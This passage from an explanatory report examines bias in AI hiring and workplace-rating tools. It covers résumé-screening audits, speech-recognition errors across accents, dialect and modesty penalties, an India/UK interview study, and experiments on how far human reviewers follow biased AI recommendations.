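Other audits have produced mixed results. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models released up to 2024 on jobs in 40 occupational groups. School names affected scores in 40% of the groups with Llama 3.1, up from 20% with the previous version, but had almost no effect with GPT-4o. The effects did not always favour the Ivy League, and in some groups Llama 3.1 slightly preferred graduates of historically Black colleges. The Illinois students found no significant effect of prestigious schools and employers. The size of any prestige effect seems to depend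 on the model and the task, so an employer has to test the tool it uses.

An audit that tests only names can miss bias against other details on a résumé, such as the candidate's university. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared fourteen models on paired résumés with White-coded and Black-coded names. Every model released in 2024 or later had either no gap or a small one in favour of the Black-coded names. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache also found no significant effect of Anglo, Latino or Arabic names in the models that marked down the Ecuadorian university.

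The format of the test also affects the result. *Beyond the Name* (2026) analysed 41,717 paired comparisons and found that when a model was forced to choose between two résumés, the order and layout of the options alone could produce a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the 0.8 warning level. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Gemini relied more on socio-demographic characteristics when it ranked freelancers side by side than when it scored them one at a time. An employer that uses a tool to rank people should therefore test it on rankings and swap the order of the candidates to check that the result stays the same.

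None of these audits varied unpaid internships, so the concern about them comes from reasoning about how the tools work. Internships provide real experience, which an employer can reasonably credit. But only people with savings or family support can work for three months without pay. A tool that matches job titles will match "marketing intern" to a marketing vacancy, but not "shelf stacker". An applicant who stacked shelves may have had less practice at marketing, but not having the internship isn't evidence that they wanted to do it less, because they may have spent that summer earning the rent.

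### Gig work, low rates and online tests

Digital platforms keep detailed records, but only of what happens there. Hoffmann and colleagues, who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, varied experience and platform history independently in their invented profiles of web developers. Gemini deducted 2.25 points out of 10 from freelancers with less experience than the project required. It also deducted 1.2 points from those with no platform history, however many years they had worked elsewhere. A single completed project halved that penalty. A developer with nine years of work for private clients, or of informal work for friends' businesses, could therefore lose more points for being new to the platform than for having the wrong technical skills, which lowered the score by 0.7 points at most.

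Asking for less than the client's budget of €400 a day also lowered a freelancer's score, as did asking for more. The deductions ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. In its written explanations, the model treated a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience, but Hoffmann and colleagues note that it could also reflect strategy or financial urgency. A freelancer who cuts her price because the rent is due may therefore be less likely to get the job, even though her profile already states her experience.

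CV audits cannot detect equipment problems, because the researchers pass finished text straight to the model. Applicants, however, have to take online tests on whatever device they own. Suppose a test allows 20 minutes for 40 questions and an applicant answers two a minute. If her connection drops for three minutes while the clock keeps running, she answers only 34 questions, and her maximum score falls to 85%. Games that measure reaction time are even more sensitive, since a slow phone can delay every response. The final score does not show these problems, but a log of disconnections might, and a repeat test on a better device would show whether the equipment had lowered the score.

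Access to AI may create a similar, newer inequality. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference is independent of the candidate's quality. If the favoured models require a paid subscription, an applicant's score will depend partly on whether they could afford one.

### Scores for people already in the job

An employer knows much more about its employees than about its applicants, but the formulas it uses to rate employees can be just as narrow. A productivity rating usually divides output by time, which is fair only if everyone gets similar work. Suppose a standard warehouse load takes six minutes to dispatch, and a hazardous one takes fifteen because it needs extra paperwork. One dispatcher handles 80 standard loads in an eight-hour shift, or ten an hour. A colleague whom the supervisor trusts with difficult cases handles 40 standard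 and 16 hazardous loads, or seven an hour. Both work at the same speed on each type of load, but the more trusted dispatcher's rating is 30% lower. If the software credited each load with its expected time, each dispatcher would get credit for 480 minutes of work.

Shift patterns distort ratings in a similar way. If a forklift arrives within five minutes by day but takes twenty at night, when fewer drivers are on duty, the night dispatcher will show more idle time than the day dispatcher even if both work the same way. Comparing night dispatchers with each other would remove most of the distortion.

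Absence scores can be even harsher. Some British employers use the Bradford Factor, which squares the number of separate absences and multiplies the result by the total days missed. An employee who takes ten days off in one go after an operation scores 1² × 10 = 10. An employee with migraines who misses ten single days scores 10² × 10 = 1,000. The formula penalises frequent absences because unexpected single days are harder to cover than a planned fortnight. But the second employee scores a hundred times higher for the same number of days off, and a manager who sees only the score cannot tell whether the cause was migraines or skipping work.

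Lateness often depends on transport. If the first bus reaches the depot at 6.05 and the early shift starts at 6.00, an employee without a car will be late every time. A manager who sees only "11 late arrivals" may issue a warning. If the record also shows that the employee was five minutes late each time, always on an early shift, the manager can change her start time or give her later shifts. The lateness still matters, because somebody has to answer the phone at six, but a warning would do nothing to fix it.

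These errors can spread if the employer later uses the ratings to train a tool for hiring or promotion. The tool then treats the night dispatcher's wait for the forklift as a sign of poor performance, and the people it marks down may never have worked a night shift.

### People judge by class too

People also favour the well-off, and may do so more than software does. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 professionals who recruited for elite American law firms, investment banks and consultancies. They looked for competent candidates, but also for people who resembled them in leisure interests, experiences and self-presentation, and this similarity often outweighed concerns about productivity. Many leisure interests cost money, so an interviewer who warms to a fellow skier may believe she is judging personality when she is partly judging what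 the candidate's parents could afford.

Direct comparisons between people and models give the objection some support, although they concern other kinds of disadvantage. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models penalised disabled candidates, but substantially less than human employers had in earlier experiments. *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (2025) compared ratings of 736 real résumés and found that racial and gender differences were no larger in GPT-4's scores than in people's. The two sets of scores were only weakly related, so the model and the human raters often favoured different applicants. Neither study measured class, so an employer cannot use them to determine whether B would do better with a recruiter or with a formula.

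Rivera's findings are a good reason not to let reviewers override a score because a candidate seems to "fit". They are less of a problem when the reviewer has a narrower task. A reviewer's taste in sports is much less likely to affect a judgment about whether B's two years of caring are evidence of unreliability than one about whether B would be a good colleague.

A mistake in hiring software can also affect more people than a snobbish interviewer, who harms only the candidates she meets. They may have better luck with the next firm, but someone rejected by a filter for employment gaps may well be rejected there too, when nearly half of the employers with such software use the same filter.

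### Which circumstances should count

Most of what a file contains about someone's life should not influence the decision. The useful test is whether a fact changes what a piece of evidence shows about the person's ability to do the job. Even when it does, part of the original concern may remain.

| Evidence | Usual inference | Context that changes it | What may still matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year career break | Unreliable | Cared for a parent | A lapsed licence or outdated knowledge |
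| No internship | Not committed to the field | Could not afford to work unpaid | Less practice at the tasks |
| Few loads per hour | Slow | Had the most difficult loads | Speed on comparable loads |
| Unfinished online test | Low ability | Connection failed | The result of a repeat test |

By contrast, an applicant's parents' occupations, the wealth of her neighbourhood and the reputation of her school, as distinct from what she learned there, do not change what a skills test or work record means, so a reviewer should not count them for or against her. The same goes for an accent that does not affect the work. A reviewer should also read the evidence the same way for everyone. If caring for a parent explains B's career break, it explains the same break for an applicant from a rich family.

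Some tools go further and treat hardship as a reason for a higher score. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on 30,000 invented college applications. The models favoured applicants from poorer backgrounds even after the researchers controlled for academic performance, and more strongly when they had to explain their decisions. A college or an employer may want to compensate for disadvantage in this way. An employer that does should adopt this openly as a policy and check it against the law, rather than let a model or an individual reviewer introduce it case by case. Correcting B's score requires no such policy, because it only removes a deduction that the evidence did not support.

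The same distinction applies to pooled results. *PopResume* (2026) proposes an audit that splits the difference between two groups' outcomes into a part due to job-relevant qualifications and a part due to demographic proxies. In the payroll example, a gap between richer and poorer applicants would count as job-relevant if it came from the skills component, and as a proxy effect if it came from school prestige. Continuous employment is harder to classify, because its relevance depends on whether it predicts how well someone does the job. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that few studies have measured whether language models' screening decisions are valid, partly because researchers lack large sets of résumés with a known correct ranking. An employer can start with its own records, by checking whether people it hired after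 a career break performed worse than its other hires.

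## How culture and language affect what a tool measures

In a recorded interview, a candidate can describe the right experience and still lose points for how she describes it. Software may transcribe her words wrongly because of her accent, score unfamiliar grammar as poor communication, or score modesty as a lack of achievement. Her name may also suggest an ethnicity, a caste or a region. Researchers have good evidence that speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents, but much less that those mistakes lower scores. Studies of names contradict one another.

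### From speech to transcript

Many interview tools score a transcript and never analyse the sound. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes how one widely used system does this. A speech recognition service, Rev.ai, turns the recording into text. A language model converts the text into numbers, and a scoring model that HireVue trained on human ratings uses those numbers to rate a competency such as adaptability. If Rev.ai transcribes a candidate's answer wrongly because of her accent, the errors carry through to the scoring model. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* says accent and dialect play no part because the scoring uses only text, which is true of the last two stages but does not account for errors in transcription.

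The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words the candidate said

A transcript of a 200-word answer with 20 mistakes has an error rate of 10%. The rate counts every mistake equally, so a harmless missing "um" adds as much as an error that reverses the speaker's meaning. If a dispatcher says "I can't release a load without the paperwork" and the software writes "can" instead of "can't", the transcript makes a careful employee look reckless.

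HireVue reports an average word error rate below 10% for English in the United States, and rates between 7% and 10% for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. Averages by ethnicity can conceal differences of accent, since someone who grew up in Ohio and a recent arrival from Shanghai may both count as Asian. Sheard (2025), in *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, quotes an earlier version of HireVue's statement with much higher rates for non-native speakers, from 12% to 22% depending on the country. The rate for people from China was 22%, which means 44 errors in the transcript of a 200-word answer. HireVue responded that other services did worse, with rates as high as 45% for the same group.

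Newer speech recognition has not reliably closed the gap. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent the systems transcribed worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two sets. These gaps are for the worst-transcribed accents, so most second-language speakers will fare better.

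Whether speech recognition systems are becoming fairer also depends on whether the gap between groups is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared ten models on more than 300 varieties of English. When people read the same paragraph aloud, the smallest version of OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 3.6% for native speakers and 11.9% for second-language speakers, while the medium version had rates of 1.0% and 4.6%. The gap fell from 8.3 to 3.6 percentage points, but the error rate for second-language speakers rose from about three times the native speakers' rate to more than four times. The gap in points probably matters more for an interview score, because the harm to an answer depends on how many of its words are transcribed wrongly.

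Roll and Graham also found that one of the best models got about 10% of words wrong for speakers whose first language is tonal, such as Mandarin or Vietnamese, compared with about 5.5% for speakers whose first language uses stress, as English does. Unscripted speech is harder to transcribe than speech read aloud. All ten models had error rates of at least 13.9% for learners in formal speaking tests, which are closer to a job interview.

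Native speakers can have the same problem if their pronunciation differs from the standard. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) links transcription errors for African American speakers in four commercial systems to particular vowel sounds.

### Whether transcription errors change scores

The best evidence suggests that a worse transcript does not necessarily lead to a lower score. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) used two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They had each interview transcribed by a person and by four automatic methods, then trained and tested scoring models on the different transcripts. The commercial transcription services were less accurate for second-language speakers and for people of colour, but this did not meaningfully widen the differences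 between groups' average scores or make the scores reflect human ratings less accurately for one group than for another.

This may be because a scoring model draws on the whole answer, so a few wrong words seldom matter. The models were also trained on transcripts that contained such mistakes. A general-purpose chatbot has not had that training, so an employer that pastes transcripts into one should not rely on this result without running its own test. A finding about group averages also cannot rule out serious harm to one candidate, such as the dispatcher whose "can't" became "can" in the transcript.

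Transcription errors may affect human reviewers more. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 people in the United States one-minute clips from talks by Indian entrepreneurs. They used AI to give the same speaker either an American or an Indian accent, and added subtitles that were either accurate or contained real errors from Google Meet. Although viewers could hear every word, the errors lowered their ratings of the speaker on a five-point scale from 3.98 to 3.48 with the Indian accent and from 3.88 to 3.43 with the American one.

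The accent itself made no detectable difference. A candidate whose accent causes more transcription errors would therefore be marked down more, even by a viewer with no prejudice against it. The viewers were not hiring anyone, and Google Meet's transcripts averaged 31 mistakes per 100 words, far more than HireVue reports for its own service. Even so, a recruiter who checks a score by watching the video alongside its transcript may mark the candidate down for errors that had no effect on the score.

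Some tools score speech directly. HireVue's AI Interviewer, for example, can rate a candidate's English partly on fluency and pronunciation. An employer can defend such a rating for a job on an English-language helpline if the score reflects whether callers would understand the candidate. The same rating has little relevance to the job of a payroll clerk who works mostly in writing.

### Grammar and dialect

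An accurate transcript can still mislead a reader who does not know the speaker's variety of English. In Indian English, "I am working there since 2019" means the speaker started in 2019 and still works there, and someone who "passed out" of college graduated. In African American English, "she be checking the orders" means she checks them regularly. A scoring tool or a recruiter could treat all three as mistakes and lower the rating for communication. Either could also get the facts wrong, for example by missing that the checks were routine.

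Language models can be prejudiced against a dialect without expressing hostility to the people who speak it. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) distinguishes overt prejudice, which appears when a model comments on a group by name, from covert prejudice, which appears when it judges people by how they write or speak. Larger models and models trained with human feedback showed less overt but more covert prejudice. A vendor that tests its model by asking about African Americans could therefore get a reassuring answer and miss the problem. The models in that study are now old, but employers can still use its method by writing the same answer in two dialects and checking whether the scores differ.

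One of the recruitment specialists Sheard interviewed in Australia warned that if the software transcribes a candidate badly, a score meant to measure communication will measure ability in English instead.

### Modesty, self-promotion and stories

People learn different rules for talking about their own success. One candidate says "I cut delays by a fifth", and another, who did the same work, says "we were perhaps able to reduce the delays a little". *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested how language models respond to this difference by comparing confident and hedged answers to 100 interview questions. The models consistently penalised the hedged answers, even though the content was the same.

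Penalizing a candidate for hedging is sometimes reasonable. A hedge can mean that she did little of the work or does not know the figure, but it can also mean that she is careful with facts, which an employer should want in an auditor. A reviewer cannot tell which from the wording alone, but can usually find out by asking a follow-up question such as "What did you do yourself, and how did you measure the result?"

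People from different backgrounds also express enthusiasm differently. A participant in Sheard's study worried that software would favor candidates from backgrounds where people say "awesome" and "brilliant" over those from backgrounds where people express the same feeling with "good" and "I liked it". Practitioners raised such concerns in Sheard's interviews, which did not measure how often they come true.

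Interviewers also tend to expect stories in a set form: the situation, the task, what the candidate did and what came of it. Many applicants learn this form from a careers service or a relative in an office job. An applicant who never learned it may spend most of her answer on the background, or on how such problems should be handled in general, and leave out the result even if it was excellent. Two people from the same street can differ in how much interview practice they have had, so a missing result does not necessarily reflect national culture.

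### Interviews from India and the United Kingdom

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that language models gave to job seekers in India with those they gave to job seekers in the United Kingdom and Ireland (the UK group). The researchers recruited 100 people for each group. Each person recorded answers to five questions for an unspecified professional job. Whisper transcribed the recordings, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, each told to act as a recruiter, then rated every transcript from 1 to 5 on four measures. Technical faults reduced the sample to 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts.

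| Measure | GPT-4o's scores | Gemini's scores | UK advantage after adjusting for language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | Indian transcripts lower | Indian transcripts lower | 0.44 |
| Positive impression | Indian transcripts lower | Indian transcripts lower | 0.49 |
| Self-promotion | Indian transcripts lower | No significant difference | 0.28 |
| Storytelling | Indian transcripts lower | Indian transcripts lower | 0.83 |

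For the three measures on which both models agreed, median scores were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the UK ones. A gap of this size could decide many applications. If an employer set a pass mark of 3 for hireability, a candidate who scored 2.7 would fail but would pass with 0.44 more.

To look for an explanation, Rao and colleagues measured five features of each transcript: vocabulary variety, average sentence length, readability, and the shares of hedging words such as "maybe" and of assertive words such as "certainly". They then estimated how each feature related to the scores with the others held constant. The final column of the table gives the gap that remained after this adjustment. Neither hedging nor assertive words had a significant effect, which suggests that hedging was not the main reason for the lower Indian scores. This does not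 contradict the experiment with hedged answers, because that experiment deliberately changed the wording of the same answer.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the models gave higher scores for sophisticated words but lower scores for long sentences, which could hurt speakers of formal Indian English. The penalty for long sentences is doubtful, because the study's readability score falls by about one point for every extra word per sentence, and the models gave less readable transcripts higher scores. For hireability, ten more words per sentence lowered the score by 0.14 points directly but raised it by about 0.16 through lower readability. These two effects nearly cancel, leaving mainly higher scores for longer words.

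Culture may not explain the rest of the gap, because the two groups differed in other ways. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at one university. The UK participants all spoke English as their first language, half of them were 30 or older, and 36 were not students. Older candidates have usually had more jobs to tell stories about, which could help explain why the gap was largest for storytelling. The researchers also recruited the UK participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, so they may have been more used to such tasks.

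The study had no human ratings for comparison, so nobody knows whether experienced recruiters would have seen the same difference. Transcription errors may also have contributed to it. The researchers checked 30% of the transcripts by hand and found that most errors were in names, which the placeholders then removed, but they acknowledge that subtler errors may have affected the results. Both models date from 2024, and newer models may score differently. An employer that interviews in several countries has good reason to run the same comparison on its own tool, using candidates of similar age and experience and ratings from recruiters in each country.

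### Names, caste and region

Rao and colleagues also tested whether names alone changed the scores. They took 50 of the Indian transcripts and made eight versions of each, using names that suggested a man or a woman, north or south India, and upper or lower caste. GPT-4o scored all 400 versions. Caste and region had no significant effect. Gender had a small effect on two measures, but it disappeared in a stricter comparison. All the names were Indian, so the test does not show whether the model would treat Indian and British names differently. Names cannot explain the gap between the two countries, because the transcripts in that comparison had none.

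Other studies of caste have reached conflicting results. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no effect of names, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes. But it cites research by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. Rao and colleagues cite work by Khandelwal and others, who found that popular models readily repeated stereotypes about caste and religion.

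Results for race and gender also conflict. An earlier study by Wilson and Caliskan found that résumé screening with language models favoured White-associated names and disadvantaged Black men. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models preferred candidates with names typical of White women across 40 occupations, and recommended salaries that differed by up to 5% for candidates with identical qualifications. But the newer models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* showed no preference for White-associated names.

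Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks researchers gave the models. A model that associates a surname with manual work when asked to complete a sentence may still give that person's CV a fair score. Roy and colleagues point out that many audits measure such associations without checking whether they affect decisions. Results also depend on the form of the answer. A slight preference that doesn't show in a score out of ten can appear when the model must choose between two candidates, although the order of the CVs can also affect that choice.

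Models also change. Developers know about the classic test with Black-sounding and White-sounding names and may have trained newer models to pass it. Caste gets less attention, so an employer in Mumbai cannot assume that a model which passes the American test treats caste fairly. Two otherwise identical tests can also give different results if one is small, because a modest effect can easily go undetected in 50 transcripts. An audit therefore applies only to the model version, task and names used in it, and an employer should repeat it when the vendor changes the model.

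Removing names would not hide where applicants come from. One recruiter in Sheard's study, who was also a software engineer, noted that a university or previous employer can reveal it. Location filters can exclude people more directly. Sheard cites a report that LinkedIn, without telling recruiters, automatically filtered out applicants whose profile listed a different country from the job. Such a filter would reject even applicants who had already arranged to move there.

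### What a reviewer would need to know

A reviewer who sees only a low score for communication cannot tell whether the candidate explained herself badly or the software transcribed her words incorrectly. The reviewer needs both the recording and the transcript, and a reason to compare them, such as a sentence that makes no sense or contradicts the rest of the answer. HireVue's guide suggests that recruiters look at the original recording when a strong candidate scores unexpectedly low, but this works only if the recruiter already has some evidence that the candidate is strong.

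Listening helps less if the reviewer is not used to the candidate's accent. The difference between "can" and "can't" may depend on a consonant that the candidate barely pronounces, and the reviewer may make the same mistake as the software. The rest of the answer may show which word the candidate meant. If it does not, the reviewer can ask the candidate.

The reviewer also needs to know what the vendor has tested. Two recruiters in Sheard's study asked whether their tools disadvantaged candidates with accents. The vendors assured them that the tools did not, but gave no evidence. It would have been more useful to ask for the word error rate for the accents common among the firm's applicants.

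This is especially important for employers outside the countries where vendors collect most of their data. HireVue's training data includes applicants' interviews scored by human raters. In the version of HireVue's statement that Sheard examined, 78% of these applicants came from North America, 6% from Australia and New Zealand, and 5% from Asia. Sheard found no data on Australia's First Nations peoples. An Australian recruiter who knows this has a reason to look more closely at an Aboriginal applicant's low score, although the gap in the data doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

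### When a reviewer repeats the error

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who would make different mistakes. HireVue trains its scoring models to reproduce human experts' ratings, and reports an average correlation of 0.69 with those ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the experts preferred confident answers, the models will probably score those answers higher too. A recruiter who shares the preference will read the transcript of a less confident answer, agree with its low score and believe she has confirmed it independently.

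People have these preferences even when no software is involved. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026), a review of research on speech differences, reports that people rate candidates as less employable when their communication seems different. Its recommendations include structured interviews and training for panels on separating how someone speaks from how competent they are. An employer can also check how much reviewers' backgrounds affect their ratings by having people from different places evaluate the same interviews. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring* (2022) reports experiments of this kind with evaluators from two countries.

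A reviewer from the candidate's own culture can prevent some errors but may introduce others. Such a reviewer would know what an Indian candidate means by "passed out" and would be less likely to mishear the accent, but would also know the culture's prejudices. A recruiter in Delhi may recognise at once the caste that a surname suggests, which a recruiter in London may miss entirely. Field experiments that Roy and colleagues cite documented discrimination in Indian private-sector hiring long before language models existed. A reviewer from the same country may also look down on a rural accent that a foreigner would not notice. A local recruiter who learned the job in a multinational firm may apply that firm's idea of a good answer more strictly than anyone else.

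No reviewer can know every variety of English or every convention about modesty. It is more realistic to require that reviewers recognise when they are unsure and have someone to ask, such as the candidate or a colleague who knows the dialect.

### Correcting the score without a stereotype

A reviewer with a little cultural knowledge can do harm by applying a group average to individuals. Suppose a reviewer reads about the Indian and UK transcripts and adds 0.44 to the hireability score of every Indian applicant. Some of those applicants grew up speaking English at home, have ten years of experience and were not underrated by the tool, so they would get an unfair advantage. Others may have lost much more than 0.44 because of a bad transcript and would still be underrated. The correction could also be wrong on average, because part of the original gap may reflect age and experience.

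Cultural assumptions that sound kind can also lead a reviewer to replace the tool's error with her own generalisation. If she thinks that people from East Asia are modest, she may excuse a vague answer from a Korean candidate who did not prepare, then mark down an equally vague answer from a shy Canadian. She may also find a confident Korean candidate unusually pushy.

Knowing about a group can help a reviewer decide what to check, but the evidence for changing a score has to come from the candidate's own file. A reviewer who suspects a transcription error should be able to point to the words on the recording that the software got wrong. If she thinks a candidate has understated their part in a project, she can ask what they did themselves, and she should ask the same of everyone whose answer leaves this unclear. A Canadian candidate then gets the same chance to explain as a Korean one. If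 the answer shows that a colleague did most of the work, the low score was right.

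## Why reviewers follow the tool

A reviewer can have the recording, the sub-scores and time to check them, and still confirm a wrong score. Seeing the score may have shifted her own estimate towards it. She may have stopped checking because the tool is usually right, or she may expect trouble if she overrides it and is wrong. Or the tool may have generated the criteria she uses to check it. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the experiments on recruitment only partly separate them.

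### How closely people follow a recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés with and without AI recommendations. The participants came from the online panel Prolific and were not recruited as HR professionals. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control how biased it was.

In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Their names and memberships of student or ethnic associations signalled their race. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. They also removed some scenarios with faulty recommendations, which left 1,526.

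Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one racial group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured how often White candidates were the majority of those chosen. If the candidates were equally good, a reviewer with no racial preference would choose a White majority about half the time.

The experiment had six conditions: no AI, neutral AI, and moderate or severe bias in either direction. The neutral AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. The moderately biased AI favoured White candidates at the same rates as three real language models, or reversed those rates. The severely biased AI recommended both White candidates or both non-White candidates. The table shows how often the AI's recommendations, and then people's choices, favoured White candidates, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

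| Recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | People, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias for non-White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
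| Severe bias for non-White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices matched its choices so closely that the remaining differences could be due to chance. A detectable gap appeared only when the bias was severe, and even then people moved most of the way towards the AI's choices.

In the study, people favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time, meaning that two of the three interviewees came from that group. The 90% figure is for severe bias in well-paid jobs. At that rate, over ten scenarios, participants would interview 19 of the 20 candidates from the preferred group (95%) and 11 of the 20 from the other (55%), a selection-rate ratio of 0.58. With moderate bias, the preferred group had the majority 75% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.71. Both ratios are below the 0.8 warning level.

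The experiment shows that a racially biased tool can bias the choices of reviewers who show no racial preference when they work alone. It doesn't establish automation bias in the strict sense, because the four candidates were about equally good and participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker one. A recommendation is a sensible tie-breaker when the files give no reason to reject it. Each participant also saw a severely biased recommendation only once, so they had little chance to notice a pattern that would be obvious over fifty vacancies. A hiring manager who sees one shortlist every few months has the same difficulty.

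Professionals followed AI much less in a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The HR professionals hired people to add up numbers, and the bankers decided whom to lend to. The applicants were real people who had already done these tasks, so the researchers knew how each had performed and paid reviewers more for better choices.

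About a third of the reviewers had no AI. The others saw grades from either a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality to predict performance, or a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Reviewers followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, despite the warning, but they did not follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the largest gap in the analysis, reviewers chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a short summary of the study, reports that the two rates were equal but omits how low they were.

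A reviewer who followed the AI in one decision out of ten and tossed a coin for the rest would choose the option it recommended 55% of the time. To reach the 90% in Wilson's experiment, the reviewer would have to follow the AI in eight decisions out of ten. The two studies measured different choices, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is still large.

The most likely explanation is that the professionals had more grounds for disagreeing with the AI's advice. They could see each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score at a glance, and the researchers had already asked them which of these they cared about. Wilson's participants had to find differences between résumés chosen to be similar. Professional experience may also have helped, although hiring experience made no detectable difference among Wilson's participants.

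The HR professionals' independence did not improve their choices. The applicants they chose averaged 59.1 correct sums without AI and 59.9 with either AI. Always following the generic AI would have raised the average to 64.8, and always following the fair one would have raised it to 61.2.

### Why a fair tool did not make decisions fair

Reviewers in the European experiment had preferences even without AI. The study estimates that they chose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time. Reviewers in Germany chose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, while those in Italy chose the two about equally often.

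The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, and reviewers' choices moved in the same direction. Male reviewers favoured women when they worked alone but favoured men when they used the AI. Reviewers, especially those in Italy, also became less likely to choose Italians. A biased tool can therefore lead reviewers to discriminate against their own compatriots when they did not do so without it.

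The fair AI removed the overall preference for women, but reviewers in Germany continued to favour Germans. The AI gave no grade for nationality, so it neither reinforced nor countered that preference. Reviewers could still choose a German candidate over an Italian with a better overall grade.

The researchers also compared reviewers' choices with the preferences the reviewers had stated at the start. These preferences influenced choices about as strongly with the fair AI as with the generic AI or no AI. Removing gender and nationality from a tool therefore removes the tool's contribution to discrimination but not the reviewer's. The finding is still partly reassuring, because the researchers had worried that a fair AI might help prejudiced reviewers discriminate more precisely, and they found no sign of that.

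*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul and colleagues on the same experiment, describes the reviewers' behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, which fits the 55%. But the generic AI still changed who was chosen, so reviewers can take on some of a tool's bias even when they reject most of its advice.

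### Anchoring on a score

People tend to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen, which is called anchoring. Suppose a manager watches a recorded interview and would have given the candidate 7 out of 10 for communication. Because the screen already shows the tool's score of 4, she gives 5 and thinks she is being generous.

A manager who has good reason to think the tool is accurate should give its score some weight, so moving towards the score is not always a mistake. Anchoring is hard to measure because it is only the part of the movement that this reason doesn't justify.

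Gaudeul and colleagues found that the AI's grades shifted reviewers' choices even after they accounted for the applicants' characteristics. So the grades themselves influenced reviewers, beyond any agreement about facts that both they and the AI could see. But some reviewers may have trusted the grades for good reason, since the AI predicted performance better than they did.

The participants in Wilson's study who rated the recommendations as poor are better evidence of anchoring, because they had little reason to give weight to advice they considered bad. For well-paid jobs, severe bias in favour of non-White candidates still made them about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a majority of White candidates than they were without AI. However, they rated the advice only after finishing the task, so some may have formed that opinion too late to act on it.

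Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias that matched common stereotypes, recommending White candidates for well-paid jobs and non-White candidates for low-paid ones, changed choices by only 4 percentage points on average. Severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias is easier to notice when it follows a familiar stereotype. If so, a reviewer trained to look for common prejudices could miss an unusual one in a tool's recommendations.

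Neither experiment compared reviewers who saw the recommendation first with reviewers who had to record their own view first, which would be the most direct test of anchoring. Asking reviewers whether a score influenced them would not replace that test, because Gaudeul and colleagues found no relationship between how much reviewers said they had relied on the AI and how often they followed it.

### Taking a bias test first

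Wilson and colleagues also examined whether taking an implicit association test affects a person's later decisions. The test measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures when different categories share a key. Someone who is faster when "White" shares a key with "high status" probably associates the two. Some employers already use these tests in unconscious bias training.

Participants who took the test before screening résumés, rather than after, were up to 13% more likely to favour candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. For well-paid jobs, the preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. The main change for Asian candidates was that the preference for them in low-paid jobs fell by 12.6%.

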